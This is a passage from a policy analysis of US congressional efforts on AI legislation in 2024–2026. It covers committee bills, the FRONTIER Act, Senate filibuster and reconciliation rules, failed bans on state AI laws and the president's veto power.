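The eleventh bill may be the USA Act, which covers international technical standards for AI and other technologies. The House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup of H.R. 3168, H.R. 8437, and H.R. 9326* (2026) lists it on the agenda for July 21, alongside bills on earthquakes, geothermal energy and biology. The count may instead include the FRONTIER Act, which had not cleared any committee. The records support a count of ten for the June meeting.

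Several of the ten bills also revived proposals older than the draft. The Science Committee had approved versions of at least four of them in September 2024 (Axios, 2024). One was the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers and students shared access to computing power and data.

None of the ten bills would put a binding duty on frontier developers. They mostly direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, to write voluntary guidelines, or the National Science Foundation to pay for training. One would write the government's AI testing center into law, but the House Science Committee stresses in *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* that the bill forbids the center to make or enforce rules. Another would set up a voluntary program for reporting flaws in AI systems.

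This helps explain why the committee agreed so easily. Most of the bills passed unanimously, and the other two drew one opposing vote each. Members also put off deciding how much money the testing center should get, which was the hardest question about it. The bill offered $20 million a year. Obernolte, its sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment to make it $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Babin supported an increase but warned the committee not to "undermine future progress on the bill".

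The Science Committee's bills had agreement in committee, but by September 17 the House schedule was holding them up. None had reached the floor, and Obernolte that day called the process "frustratingly slow" and said that the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. House leaders had made time for another technology bill a day earlier. The House voted 417 to 3 to pass a bill on who pays for the power grid upgrades that data centers need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

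### The FRONTIER Act

The binding duties went into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House sent it to Energy and Commerce "and in addition" to Science, for a period that the Speaker would set later. Splitting the draft reduced the number of committees for the frontier rules from as many as eight to two. It also kept both sides of the main trade, duties on developers and limits on state laws, in the same bill.

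The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places more duties on larger developers. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a report on it and disclose serious safety incidents. A developer with over $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years must also publish a plan for catastrophic risks and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures continuously.

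The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding of danger.

The limits on state law changed in each version of the proposal:

| Version | State rules it would displace | State rules it would leave in force |
|---|---|---|
| Draft of June 4 | Laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models, for three years unless Congress renews the freeze | Laws on the use of AI; general privacy, consumer and civil rights laws |
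| FRONTIER Act, July 23 | New obligations on developers covering catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws; rules on use and deployment; protections for minors; rules on the state's own purchases and use of AI |
| Trahan's outline of November 19 | Weaker rules than the federal ones | Stronger rules than the federal ones |

The three-year limit comes from the June draft, although critics, including the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, have attributed it to the FRONTIER Act. The summary from Trahan's office gives no expiry date for the FRONTIER Act's version. The July bill is narrower but may last longer. It targets laws on catastrophic risk, while the June draft would have displaced laws such as California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data.

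The July wording is also unclear about whether it covers existing state laws. A ban on "new substantive obligations" could be read as exempting them, but the summary from Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law as the kind of statute the clause is meant to cover.

Energy and Commerce controlled the next step. On September 16 its Republican chair, Brett Guthrie, would not say when the committee would vote on a bipartisan AI proposal, apparently this one. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark 2026), a post on an investment blog, reports that Guthrie said the vote might not come until 2027. This Congress ends in early January, so by then the bill will have lapsed, and a Democrat will chair the committee. Guthrie could let the bill die by delaying the vote, without opposing it.

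Obernolte said the next day that he hoped for a hearing in November, but none seems to have taken place by the end of that month. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), published on November 29, follows the bill from its introduction to Trahan's revisions and mentions no hearing. On December 1 a Science subcommittee scheduled a session on AI, but the House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing* (2026) describes the session's subject as how AI is "improving American lives and advancing discovery".

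Trahan had been under pressure over preemption from the start. When she released the June draft, House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI agenda, Broadband Breakfast reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors stronger AI safeguards, ran advertisements in her home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

Her outline of November 19, two weeks after the Democrats' election victory, dropped most of what industry had wanted on preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that it would also require more outside verification and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that developers would face disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Trahan had not released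 the full text by November 29, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte.

The change of chair makes this strategy more attractive. Trahan needed a Republican partner to have any chance of a hearing in the old Congress, but in the new one a chair from her own party can schedule her version without Obernolte's support. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted by Broadband Breakfast, expects that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting the concessions they negotiated in 2026.

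Winning over the committee would still leave obstacles in the Senate and the White House. Preemption was the main thing the July bill offered people who wanted lighter rules. Without it, the bill may get through Energy and Commerce more easily but have a harder time becoming law.

Trahan's change at least removes one possible objection among Democrats. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones. He is also drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, so the new majority may have to choose between two similar bills from its own members.

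### The Senate Commerce bills of 2024

The Senate had already shown that committee approval does not guarantee passage. On July 31, 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by Democrat Maria Cantwell, approved nine AI bills, as described in FedScoop's *Senate Commerce Committee advances several bills on AI*. They included the Senate version of the CREATE AI Act and bills on AI education, training for small businesses and public awareness. OpenAI and Google had each endorsed several of the bills before the committee.

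Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, objected to several of the bills. He argued that they would over-regulate American companies and help China, and he accused AI companies of exaggerating the dangers to win laws that favored them. The committee voted down his amendment to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, withdrew his bill to study AI's energy use because it lacked support.

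By September 2024 the House Science Committee had approved the CREATE AI Act too, so it was ready for a floor vote in both chambers, but it did not become law before that Congress ended. Its sponsors reintroduced it, and in June 2026 the Science Committee approved it again, by 29 votes to 0. The bill on AI education went through the same steps.

Cruz's objections do not fully explain the failure. He was in the minority in 2024 and lost in committee. On the floor, though, a single objection could have blocked a quick vote, and leaders seldom spend days of debate on a minor research bill. A bill with hardly any opponents can therefore die because nobody who controls the schedule treats it as urgent. This bill would also have had to pass the House, which had a Republican majority.

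Cruz had lost the votes in July 2024, but he became the committee's chair after Republicans won the Senate in the 2024 election. As chair, he decided which AI bills the committee would consider.

Markey's 2024 bill would have created a voluntary system for reporting AI's environmental effects. The stronger 2026 version would require yearly reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. In the House, it went to the Science Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and it has to get through both.

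### From closed forums to a select committee

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, tried to work around the committee system in 2023. He held nine closed meetings, called AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from technology executives and other guests. In a 2024 report, the bipartisan group behind the forums recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV.

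The forums could inform senators but could not amend a bill or send one to the floor. Any proposal from the forums still had to go through the usual committees or rely on Schumer to bypass them. Bills on deceptive AI in elections, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed while he was majority leader.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, partly blame secrecy. They objected to the closed format in 2023, and they argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they mattered. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations.

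Secrecy alone cannot explain the lack of progress, because the Senate Commerce bills also stalled, even though they went through an open meeting with recorded objections. Open hearings might have built public pressure on Senate leaders, but they would not have given the forums any power over legislation.

In 2026 several senators proposed a more permanent body. On September 24 Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, asked Senate leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI, a special panel outside the regular committee system. According to MeriTalk, he argued in his letter that AI affects national security, biotechnology, energy, finance and other fields that different committees oversee. The panel would coordinate their work, hold hearings, bring in technical experts and recommend policy.

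John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, made a similar proposal after the November elections. He wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate Democrats, and withheld his endorsement while he pressed them for a plan on AI. Van Hollen backed a joint committee, which would include House members. Schumer won on December 1 without saying whether he supported a new panel. His spokeswoman had said, however, that he was preparing an AI agenda with the incoming committee chairs.

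Committee chairs who would lose authority over AI have reason to be wary of the proposal. Ron Wyden, who will lead the Finance Committee, said he wanted to see the details. Bernie Sanders, who expects to lead the committee on health, education and labor, did not endorse it either. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Commerce chair, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Resistance from both parties suggests that the dispute is partly about which committees control AI policy, regardless of senators' views on regulation.

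The chairs also have a fair argument that a regular committee already knows the agencies that would enforce a new law. A separate AI panel would have to learn how each agency works or depend on the committees it was supposed to coordinate.

The case for a single panel is stronger in the House, where the Speaker can send a broad bill to many committees. The Senate normally sends a bill only to the committee that handles its main subject. A Senate panel might still help senators avoid writing conflicting bills. For instance, the Senate's homeland security committee approved separate rules on how federal agencies buy AI on the same day in 2024 that the Commerce Committee approved its nine bills.

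Whether a new panel would make legislation easier depends on its powers. In his letter, Luján asks for recommendations but does not specify the panel's jurisdiction. If the panel could not send bills to the floor, every proposal would still have to pass through Commerce or another regular committee, so the existing chokepoints would remain. Such a panel would add no formal veto, but a reluctant chair could justify delay by saying the committee should wait for the panel's advice.

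From 2007 to 2011, the House had an advisory select committee on climate change, which held hearings but could not report bills. The select committee may have helped build support, but the sponsors of the climate bill that the House passed in 2009 still needed the Energy and Commerce Committee to report it.

A Senate AI committee with the power to report bills might add another stage to the legislative process if existing committees kept their claims to jurisdiction. It would remove a stage only if the Senate gave it sole authority over AI bills or let its bills go straight to the floor. Existing chairs would lose the most under either change. Senators could also filibuster the resolution creating the committee, so supporters might need 60 votes to set it up.

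## The Senate's sixty-vote rule and the routes around it

A bill that gets past a Senate committee still needs time on the floor. The Senate can pass it in minutes if every senator agrees, but if even one objects, supporters usually need 60 votes and several days.

### Cloture, holds and unanimous consent

Senators filibuster a bill by refusing to let debate end, and the Senate can overrule them with a vote called cloture. Sixteen senators sign a motion, the Senate lets a day pass, and then it votes. Cloture requires the votes of three fifths of all sitting senators, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against it. Opponents who lose can still insist on up to 30 more hours of consideration. Supporters may also need cloture on the motion to take up the bill, so even a bill with 60 reliable votes can occupy the Senate for a week or more.

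Unanimous consent avoids the delay as long as no senator objects. Senators who plan to object usually tell their party's leader in advance. This notice is called a hold, and leaders seldom bring up a bill that has one. A hold is weaker than a veto because 60 senators can overcome it, but it can be just as effective when the bill is too minor or time is too short for anyone to try.

Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked two AI bills by objecting on consecutive days in September 2026. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried to pass the first, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent on September 29. Belmore reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection blocks* (2026) that Warner promised to keep pushing for the bill but expected Congress to stay away until after the November elections.

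The second was the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over AI-generated copies of their voice or likeness. Its sponsor was a fellow Republican, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, and Cruz had voted for it in committee that summer. On the floor, he said it still raised free speech problems and offered to work on it with her. Chris Coons, a Democratic co-sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is", according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The sponsors may have had 60 votes, but they had no time to find out because the Senate was about to leave.

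### Who casts the sixtieth vote

The party split sets the minimum number of votes that a bill needs from the other side.

| Congress | Democrats and allied independents | Republicans | Republicans needed if every Democrat supports a bill | Democrats needed if every Republican supports a bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | 51 | 49 | 9 | 11 |
| 2025–26 | 47 | 53 | 13 | 7 |
| 2027–28 | 56 | 44 | 4 | 16 |

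Democrats have generally been more willing to impose duties on AI developers, and Republicans to override state laws. If all Democrats had supported new duties, the sixtieth vote would have come from the ninth most willing Republican in 2023–24 and the thirteenth in 2025–26. From January 2027, it comes from the fourth. If all Republicans support preemption, the sixtieth vote comes from the seventh most willing Democrat in 2025–26 and the sixteenth from January 2027.

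A few senators can stop a bill even when they are too few to win a cloture vote, by making it too troublesome to attach to urgent legislation. In 2024 several AI measures had support from both parties and from industry, including one to put the government's AI Safety Institute into law. Their sponsors hoped to attach them to must-pass bills, but a few Republicans, including Cruz, refused, according to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024). Cruz regarded the measures as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation.

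The clearest cloture vote on an AI-related bill came on September 30, 2026, when a bill on who pays for data centers' grid upgrades failed to advance in the Senate, 57 to 43. The House had passed it almost unanimously. In the Senate, it needed at least seven Democratic votes, as the Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026) notes, and got four.

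The 43 Democrats who voted no did not necessarily prefer the existing law. The bill required state regulators only to consider charging data centers for the upgrades, and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, said his party wanted a mandatory rule. But nearly every House Democrat had voted for the same text. The Senate sponsor, Jon Husted of Ohio, was also fighting for reelection, and passage would have helped him. Earlier that month, Husted had tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, responded by offering his own stricter bill, and Ohio's other senator objected to it, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

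On November 9, after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill on energy permits. The bill, described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), would direct federal regulators to protect other customers from the costs of data centers. The stronger text may have won over Democrats, or they may have had less reason to deny Republicans a success once the campaign was over. Because the vote came after both the change in text and the end of the campaign, it doesn't show which mattered more.

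### Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Congress can pass some budget legislation by simple majority through reconciliation, a procedure that dates from 1974. Both chambers first adopt a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending, taxes or the debt limit by set amounts. Senate debate on the resulting bill is limited to 20 hours, which prevents a filibuster, so the bill can pass with 51 votes, or 50 plus the vice president's.

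The Byrd rule, named after Senator Robert Byrd, keeps unrelated matter out of budget reconciliation bills. A provision must change federal spending or revenue, and that change must not be "merely incidental" to some other purpose. The rule also excludes changes to Social Security and provisions that would add to the deficit after the period the bill covers. Any senator can challenge a provision, and the presiding officer rules on the challenge with the parliamentarian's advice. A provision that fails is removed unless 60 senators vote to keep it.

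Reconciliation is a poor route for most frontier-AI measures. Congress could use it to tax data centers or fund a testing laboratory. But a duty to publish a safety plan would barely affect the budget, and any revenue from fines would be incidental to the policy. A ban on state AI laws has the same problem, so in 2025 its supporters had to tie it to federal funding.

### How the ban on state AI laws failed

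The House passed its version of the budget bill in May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. One provision barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models or automated decision systems. Congress offered no federal rules in their place. Even so, the idea went further than many of its supporters had expected, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

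Cruz rewrote the ban for the Senate as a condition on federal grants, which gave it an effect on spending. States that regulated AI would lose access to money for AI and broadband. The bill set aside $500 million for AI deployment, but the money would go through BEAD, a $42 billion program that helps states build broadband networks. Advocacy groups warned that a state with AI laws might lose its share of the whole program. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) recounts that these warnings brought more scrutiny from the Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough. She had at first advised that the condition complied with the Byrd rule, but she then asked Cruz to make clear that it applied only to the new $500 million.

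The provision survived her review, so its supporters no longer needed Democratic votes. But some Republicans also opposed it, and several argued that it would let deepfakes spread, endanger jobs and intrude on the states, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). By late June, a group of hardline Republicans was working with Democrats to defeat it, The Texas Tribune reported in *Ted Cruz wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2025).

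Blackburn was the most outspoken of them. Tennessee had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice, and the state's music industry wanted to keep that law. On Sunday, June 29, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that cut the ban from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses.

Even a law covered by the exceptions could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and states would have to show that theirs did not, according to Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025). Opponents said companies could use such vague wording to challenge almost any state law. One road safety group feared for state rules on self-driving vehicles, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*.

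Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday. She said Congress should not block the states until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law, as *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports. She then joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, on an amendment to remove the provision, and Susan Collins of Maine also became a sponsor. Josh Hawley of Missouri and Rand Paul of Kentucky had publicly opposed the ban since June, so at least four Republicans were against it, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025).

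An amendment needs a majority and fails on a tie. If all 47 Democrats voted to remove the ban, the four Republicans brought the total to 51, just enough for the amendment to pass. Had Blackburn stayed with Cruz, the vote would have been 50 to 50 and the ban would have remained. Cruz said the compromise could have "passed easily" if she had not backed out, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He was probably right that her vote was decisive, but the publicly stated positions suggest the result would have been very close.

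In the early hours of July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Blackburn, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators*, cites the margin as a rare case of unanimity in Congress. The margin is weak evidence of what senators wanted, because Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Once the ban had lost its majority, its supporters had nothing to gain by going on record for it. They also had to protect the larger budget bill, which the Senate passed later that day by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Losing one more Republican vote over AI would have defeated it.

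The ban failed because too few Republicans supported it, not because of the filibuster. It needed only a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats, with the vice president available to break a tie. Passage therefore depended on winning a fiftieth Republican vote, rather than the seven Democratic votes that would have been needed to reach sixty.

The sixty-vote rule may have contributed indirectly to the ban's defeat. It pushed the ban into a budget bill, where the Byrd rule turned it into a threat to broadband money and gave senators a new reason to worry about their own states. Blackburn wanted federal protections for children before she would agree to override state laws, but the Byrd rule kept those protections out of a budget bill. An ordinary bill could have combined them with the ban, but it would have needed votes from seven Democrats.

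### Preemption and chip controls in the defense bill

Congress has passed an annual defense bill for more than six decades. The two chambers negotiate its final text, and members often use it to carry measures that would never get floor time of their own. The bill still needs 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, but attaching a measure to it makes voting no harder, because a senator who objects to one provision has to oppose the whole bill. The need to pass the bill can also work against a measure's sponsors, because leaders will leave out anything that might keep the bill from passing.

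In late 2025 Cruz and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, proposed using the defense bill to preempt state AI laws, with strong encouragement from President Trump. People familiar with the plan soon called it "a long shot" and "dead", according to GigaLaw's *White House Plan to Block States' AI Laws Called Likely to Fail* (2025). In early December Scalise conceded that the bill was not the "best place" for it, Transformer reports in *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, called the measure "controversial", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

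The proposal's opponents from July had held together. They ranged from Bernie Sanders to the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and included child safety groups and people worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Transformer argues that the proposal failed both times because it would have removed state rules without a meaningful federal standard to replace them.

That explanation fits the July vote well, since Republicans could have passed the ban alone. It is harder to test for the defense bill, where preemption faced Republican critics such as Hawley and also needed votes from seven Democrats. The leaders dropped it before either group had to vote, and either obstacle might have been enough to stop it.

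Congress then enacted the defense bill with modest AI provisions. Intelligence agencies must evaluate the safety, effectiveness and fairness of the models they use, and they may not force suppliers to alter models to favor particular viewpoints, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). That same month, Trump turned to an executive order against state AI laws.

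Waiting has not helped the supporters of preemption, because every new state law moves the status quo further from what they want. "The longer you wait, the harder it gets", said Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

Lawmakers are using the fiscal 2027 defense bill to advance limits on AI chip sales to China. By mid-October 2026, the House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The Senate text includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, by Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, according to Radar Online's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The act would give Congress more control over exports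 of advanced AI chips.

Supporters wanted a stronger version in the final bill. Lau and colleagues report that a revised OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese users from accessing them remotely. Members were also circulating language from the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the BLADE Act.

Events in November helped them. Licensing records released on November 19 showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia said it had since stopped sending its H200 chips to China. Members of both parties were also criticizing how the department had handled a smuggling investigation of Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer in Singapore.

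On December 1, the chip restrictions were still only proposals for the final defense bill. House leaders of both parties supported them, as they never did preemption, so a chip provision is less likely to endanger the bill. But Indivisible, a progressive group, has urged Senate Democrats to block a "business-as-usual" defense bill and to cut off money for the war in Iran. If Democrats blocked the bill, the chip limits would fail too.

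### The Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks

In 2026 Senators Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota tried to write a frontier-AI bill that could get 60 votes. Thune controlled the Senate's schedule, Cruz controlled the committee, and Klobuchar was the senior Democrat in the talks.

Reuters reported the outline in September, and Stan (2026) sets out its terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Another version under discussion would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators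 Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

This traded strictness for uniformity, which the 2025 ban did not do. The senators were at one point close to proposing a bill, but they put the agreement on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to a Punchbowl report that Newsquawk relays in *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek or impose injunctions.

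Anthropic had no vote, so the delay was the senators' choice. A company's objections matter when negotiators want its endorsement or fear that it will persuade their colleagues. The dispute over blocking models also mattered in itself. Under the terms Reuters reported, the government would act first and the company would then have to sue. A draft bill that Anthropic later shared with members of Congress reverses the order. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and could do so only for a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The model would stay available until the judge ruled, which would favor the developer.

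Cruz had planned a markup of AI bills before the August recess. He told Politico in June that it would cover legislation with "a real chance of passing into law", according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. He later dropped it, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

Blackburn had a competing proposal to combine preemption with children's online safety and the NO FAKES Act in one package. Reports on Cruz's position conflict. Politico said he had told Trump the package had no realistic path through the Senate, while Punchbowl later said he would support it. By the end of September he was blocking the standalone NO FAKES Act.

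Alarm about AI made the talks more urgent in early September, after a departing Anthropic researcher warned that laboratories were building systems they could not control. Klobuchar said that Congress had to "act now and not wait", and Cruz called the subject "scary stuff", according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. On September 10, a bill seemed likely within days, according to Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026).

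The optimism about the talks lasted about a day. Gold (2026) reports in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that Cantwell had already aired concerns about the talks in public, and that senators still disagreed on how far the bill should go. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts. On October 7, Cantwell released her own plan, which includes federal standards, continuous testing by government and outside experts, and independent audits before a model's release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

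On September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar acknowledged that the committee would not act before the election. "We don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill", Cruz said, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the talks as being at a standstill. The same day, Cruz objected to Warner's bill. In November he talked about finding common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

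The sixty-vote rule shaped the talks from the start, although the Senate never held a cloture vote on the proposal because the senators never agreed on a text. Republicans had a majority on the Commerce Committee and could have approved a bill without Democrats, but Cruz saw little point because it would have fallen seven votes short on the floor. He needed Klobuchar to bring at least six other Democrats with her. Cantwell's criticism made that harder, because Democratic senators often follow their senior member on a committee.

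A lower threshold might not have produced a law. Republicans could have ignored Cantwell, but they would still have had to agree among themselves on a duty of care and a power to block models, and a year earlier they could not agree on preemption alone.

### The 2026 elections and the future of the filibuster

The November elections gave Democrats 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. Democrats also won at least 259 House seats to 173, according to a count Lau and colleagues published on December 1. Cantwell is in line to lead the Commerce Committee again, so Cruz will lose control of its agenda, but he will keep his right to object to unanimous consent.

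Democrats will be four votes short of cloture, so a bill that wins over only four Republicans will need every Democrat. The National Law Review expects the shortfall to favor bills that already have sponsors in both parties, such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. It also expects Democrats to disagree about which safeguards to adopt. Their proposals range from standards written by a federal agency to a charter for AI firms like the one banks need.

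Some Democrats want to abolish the filibuster. Indivisible has asked them to do it on the first day of the session. Warren suggests that Democrats first use reconciliation where they can and bring other popular bills to a vote. If Republicans block those bills, she would "clear away Senate filibuster rules". James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, argues that a majority has the right to govern.

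Other senators fear that ending the rule would let narrow majorities pass laws without lasting support in both parties. John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat who once opposed the filibuster, now defends it. Schumer ignored a question on the subject, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster* (2026).

Senators can end the filibuster with a simple majority. Closing debate on a change to the written rule can take a two-thirds vote, but a majority can vote to interpret the rule differently, and the new reading becomes a precedent. Democrats did this for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans did it for Supreme Court nominees in 2017. Vance would break a tie against the Democrats, so they can lose no more than five of their 56 votes. If Fetterman holds to his position, another five defections would save the filibuster. In 2022 two Democratic senators,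 Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, were enough to save it. Thune faced similar demands from conservatives over a voter identification bill in 2026 and said repeatedly that he did not have the votes.

Ending the filibuster would change AI law less than the filibuster's critics hope, at least while Trump is president. A safety bill could then pass the Senate with Democratic votes alone, but Trump could veto it, and an override would need 11 Republican senators, far more than cloture does. In the earlier example, the gridlock interval, the range in which no status quo can change, would shrink only from 2–7 to 2–5. The override requirement sets the low end, so weak rules would be as hard to strengthen as before.

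The main exception would be a bill that Trump would sign but 41 Republican senators would block. Such a bill is conceivable, because he has said he favors kill switches for AI systems. Without the filibuster, Democrats could negotiate with him directly and ignore the Senate Republicans.

Ending the sixty-vote rule would have larger effects once one party again holds the House, the Senate and the presidency. Democrats could then enact audits, liability and blocking powers with 51 votes. Republicans could override state AI laws with 51 votes, and they could add the protections for children that Blackburn asked for in 2025, because the Byrd rule does not apply to ordinary bills.

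## The president's veto and executive orders

Until President Trump's term ends in January 2029, an AI bill that both chambers pass needs either his acceptance or enough votes to override his veto. He can also change some AI policy on his own, and Congress would need his acceptance or a veto override to reverse those changes.

### Overriding a veto

A vetoed bill returns to the chamber where it began. If two thirds of the members voting there pass it again, it goes to the other chamber, where the same majority makes it law. With every member voting, an override takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. Democrats will begin the new Congress with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. That is roughly 18 percent of the Republicans in the House and 25 percent of those in the Senate, so an override will probably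 be harder in the Senate.

A bill that attracts every Democrat and between four and ten Republican senators can pass the Senate but does not have enough votes to override a veto. Suppose the status quo is at 0 on the strictness scale, Trump's ideal point is 2, and the senator whose vote decides an override is at 1. Trump accepts anything below 4, and no stricter bill can become law, whether the median senator is at 5 or 9. If Trump moves to 2.5, the limit rises to 5. Electing more senators who want strict rules does not raise the limit until there are enough of them to override a veto.

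Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode him once, on the annual defense bill, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's 'Mr Veto' Threat Sends Chilling Message as Democrats Close in*. He vetoed two more in December 2025, and the House sustained both vetoes the next month. Congress had unanimously passed one of those bills, which would have extended federal support for a water pipeline in Colorado. A large majority for an AI bill therefore does not guarantee the two thirds needed to override a veto, because members of the president's party would have to oppose him openly.

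Trump may also have vetoed the pipeline bill for reasons that had little to do with the pipeline. His message to Congress cited the cost to taxpayers, but *Trump issues first veto of second term, blocks Colorado water pipeline* (Crerar, 2025) points out that he had publicly promised to retaliate against Colorado for imprisoning Tina Peters, a former county clerk convicted of tampering with election systems. If retaliation was his motive, no change to the bill's terms would have prevented the veto.

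A president can also leave a bill unsigned. If Congress stays in session, the bill becomes law after ten days, which might suit a president who wants neither to endorse an AI bill nor to block it. If Congress has adjourned and he cannot return the bill, it dies without an override vote. This pocket veto is a risk for any AI bill that passes in the last days of a Congress.

Sponsors can make a veto politically harder by attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill, because the president cannot strike out a single provision. El Cronista's *Veto, veto, veto* predicts that government funding will be the first test of Trump's threats, since federal agencies close without it. Trump may still veto a must-pass bill, as he did with a defense bill in his first term.

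### What Trump has said about AI rules

In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025). In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". Both statements leave room for a federal law that imposes mild duties, provided it overrides state laws.

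The administration opposed similar duties at the state level. In February 2026 the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's AI transparency bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The president has no formal power over state bills, but his opposition carries weight with legislators in his party.

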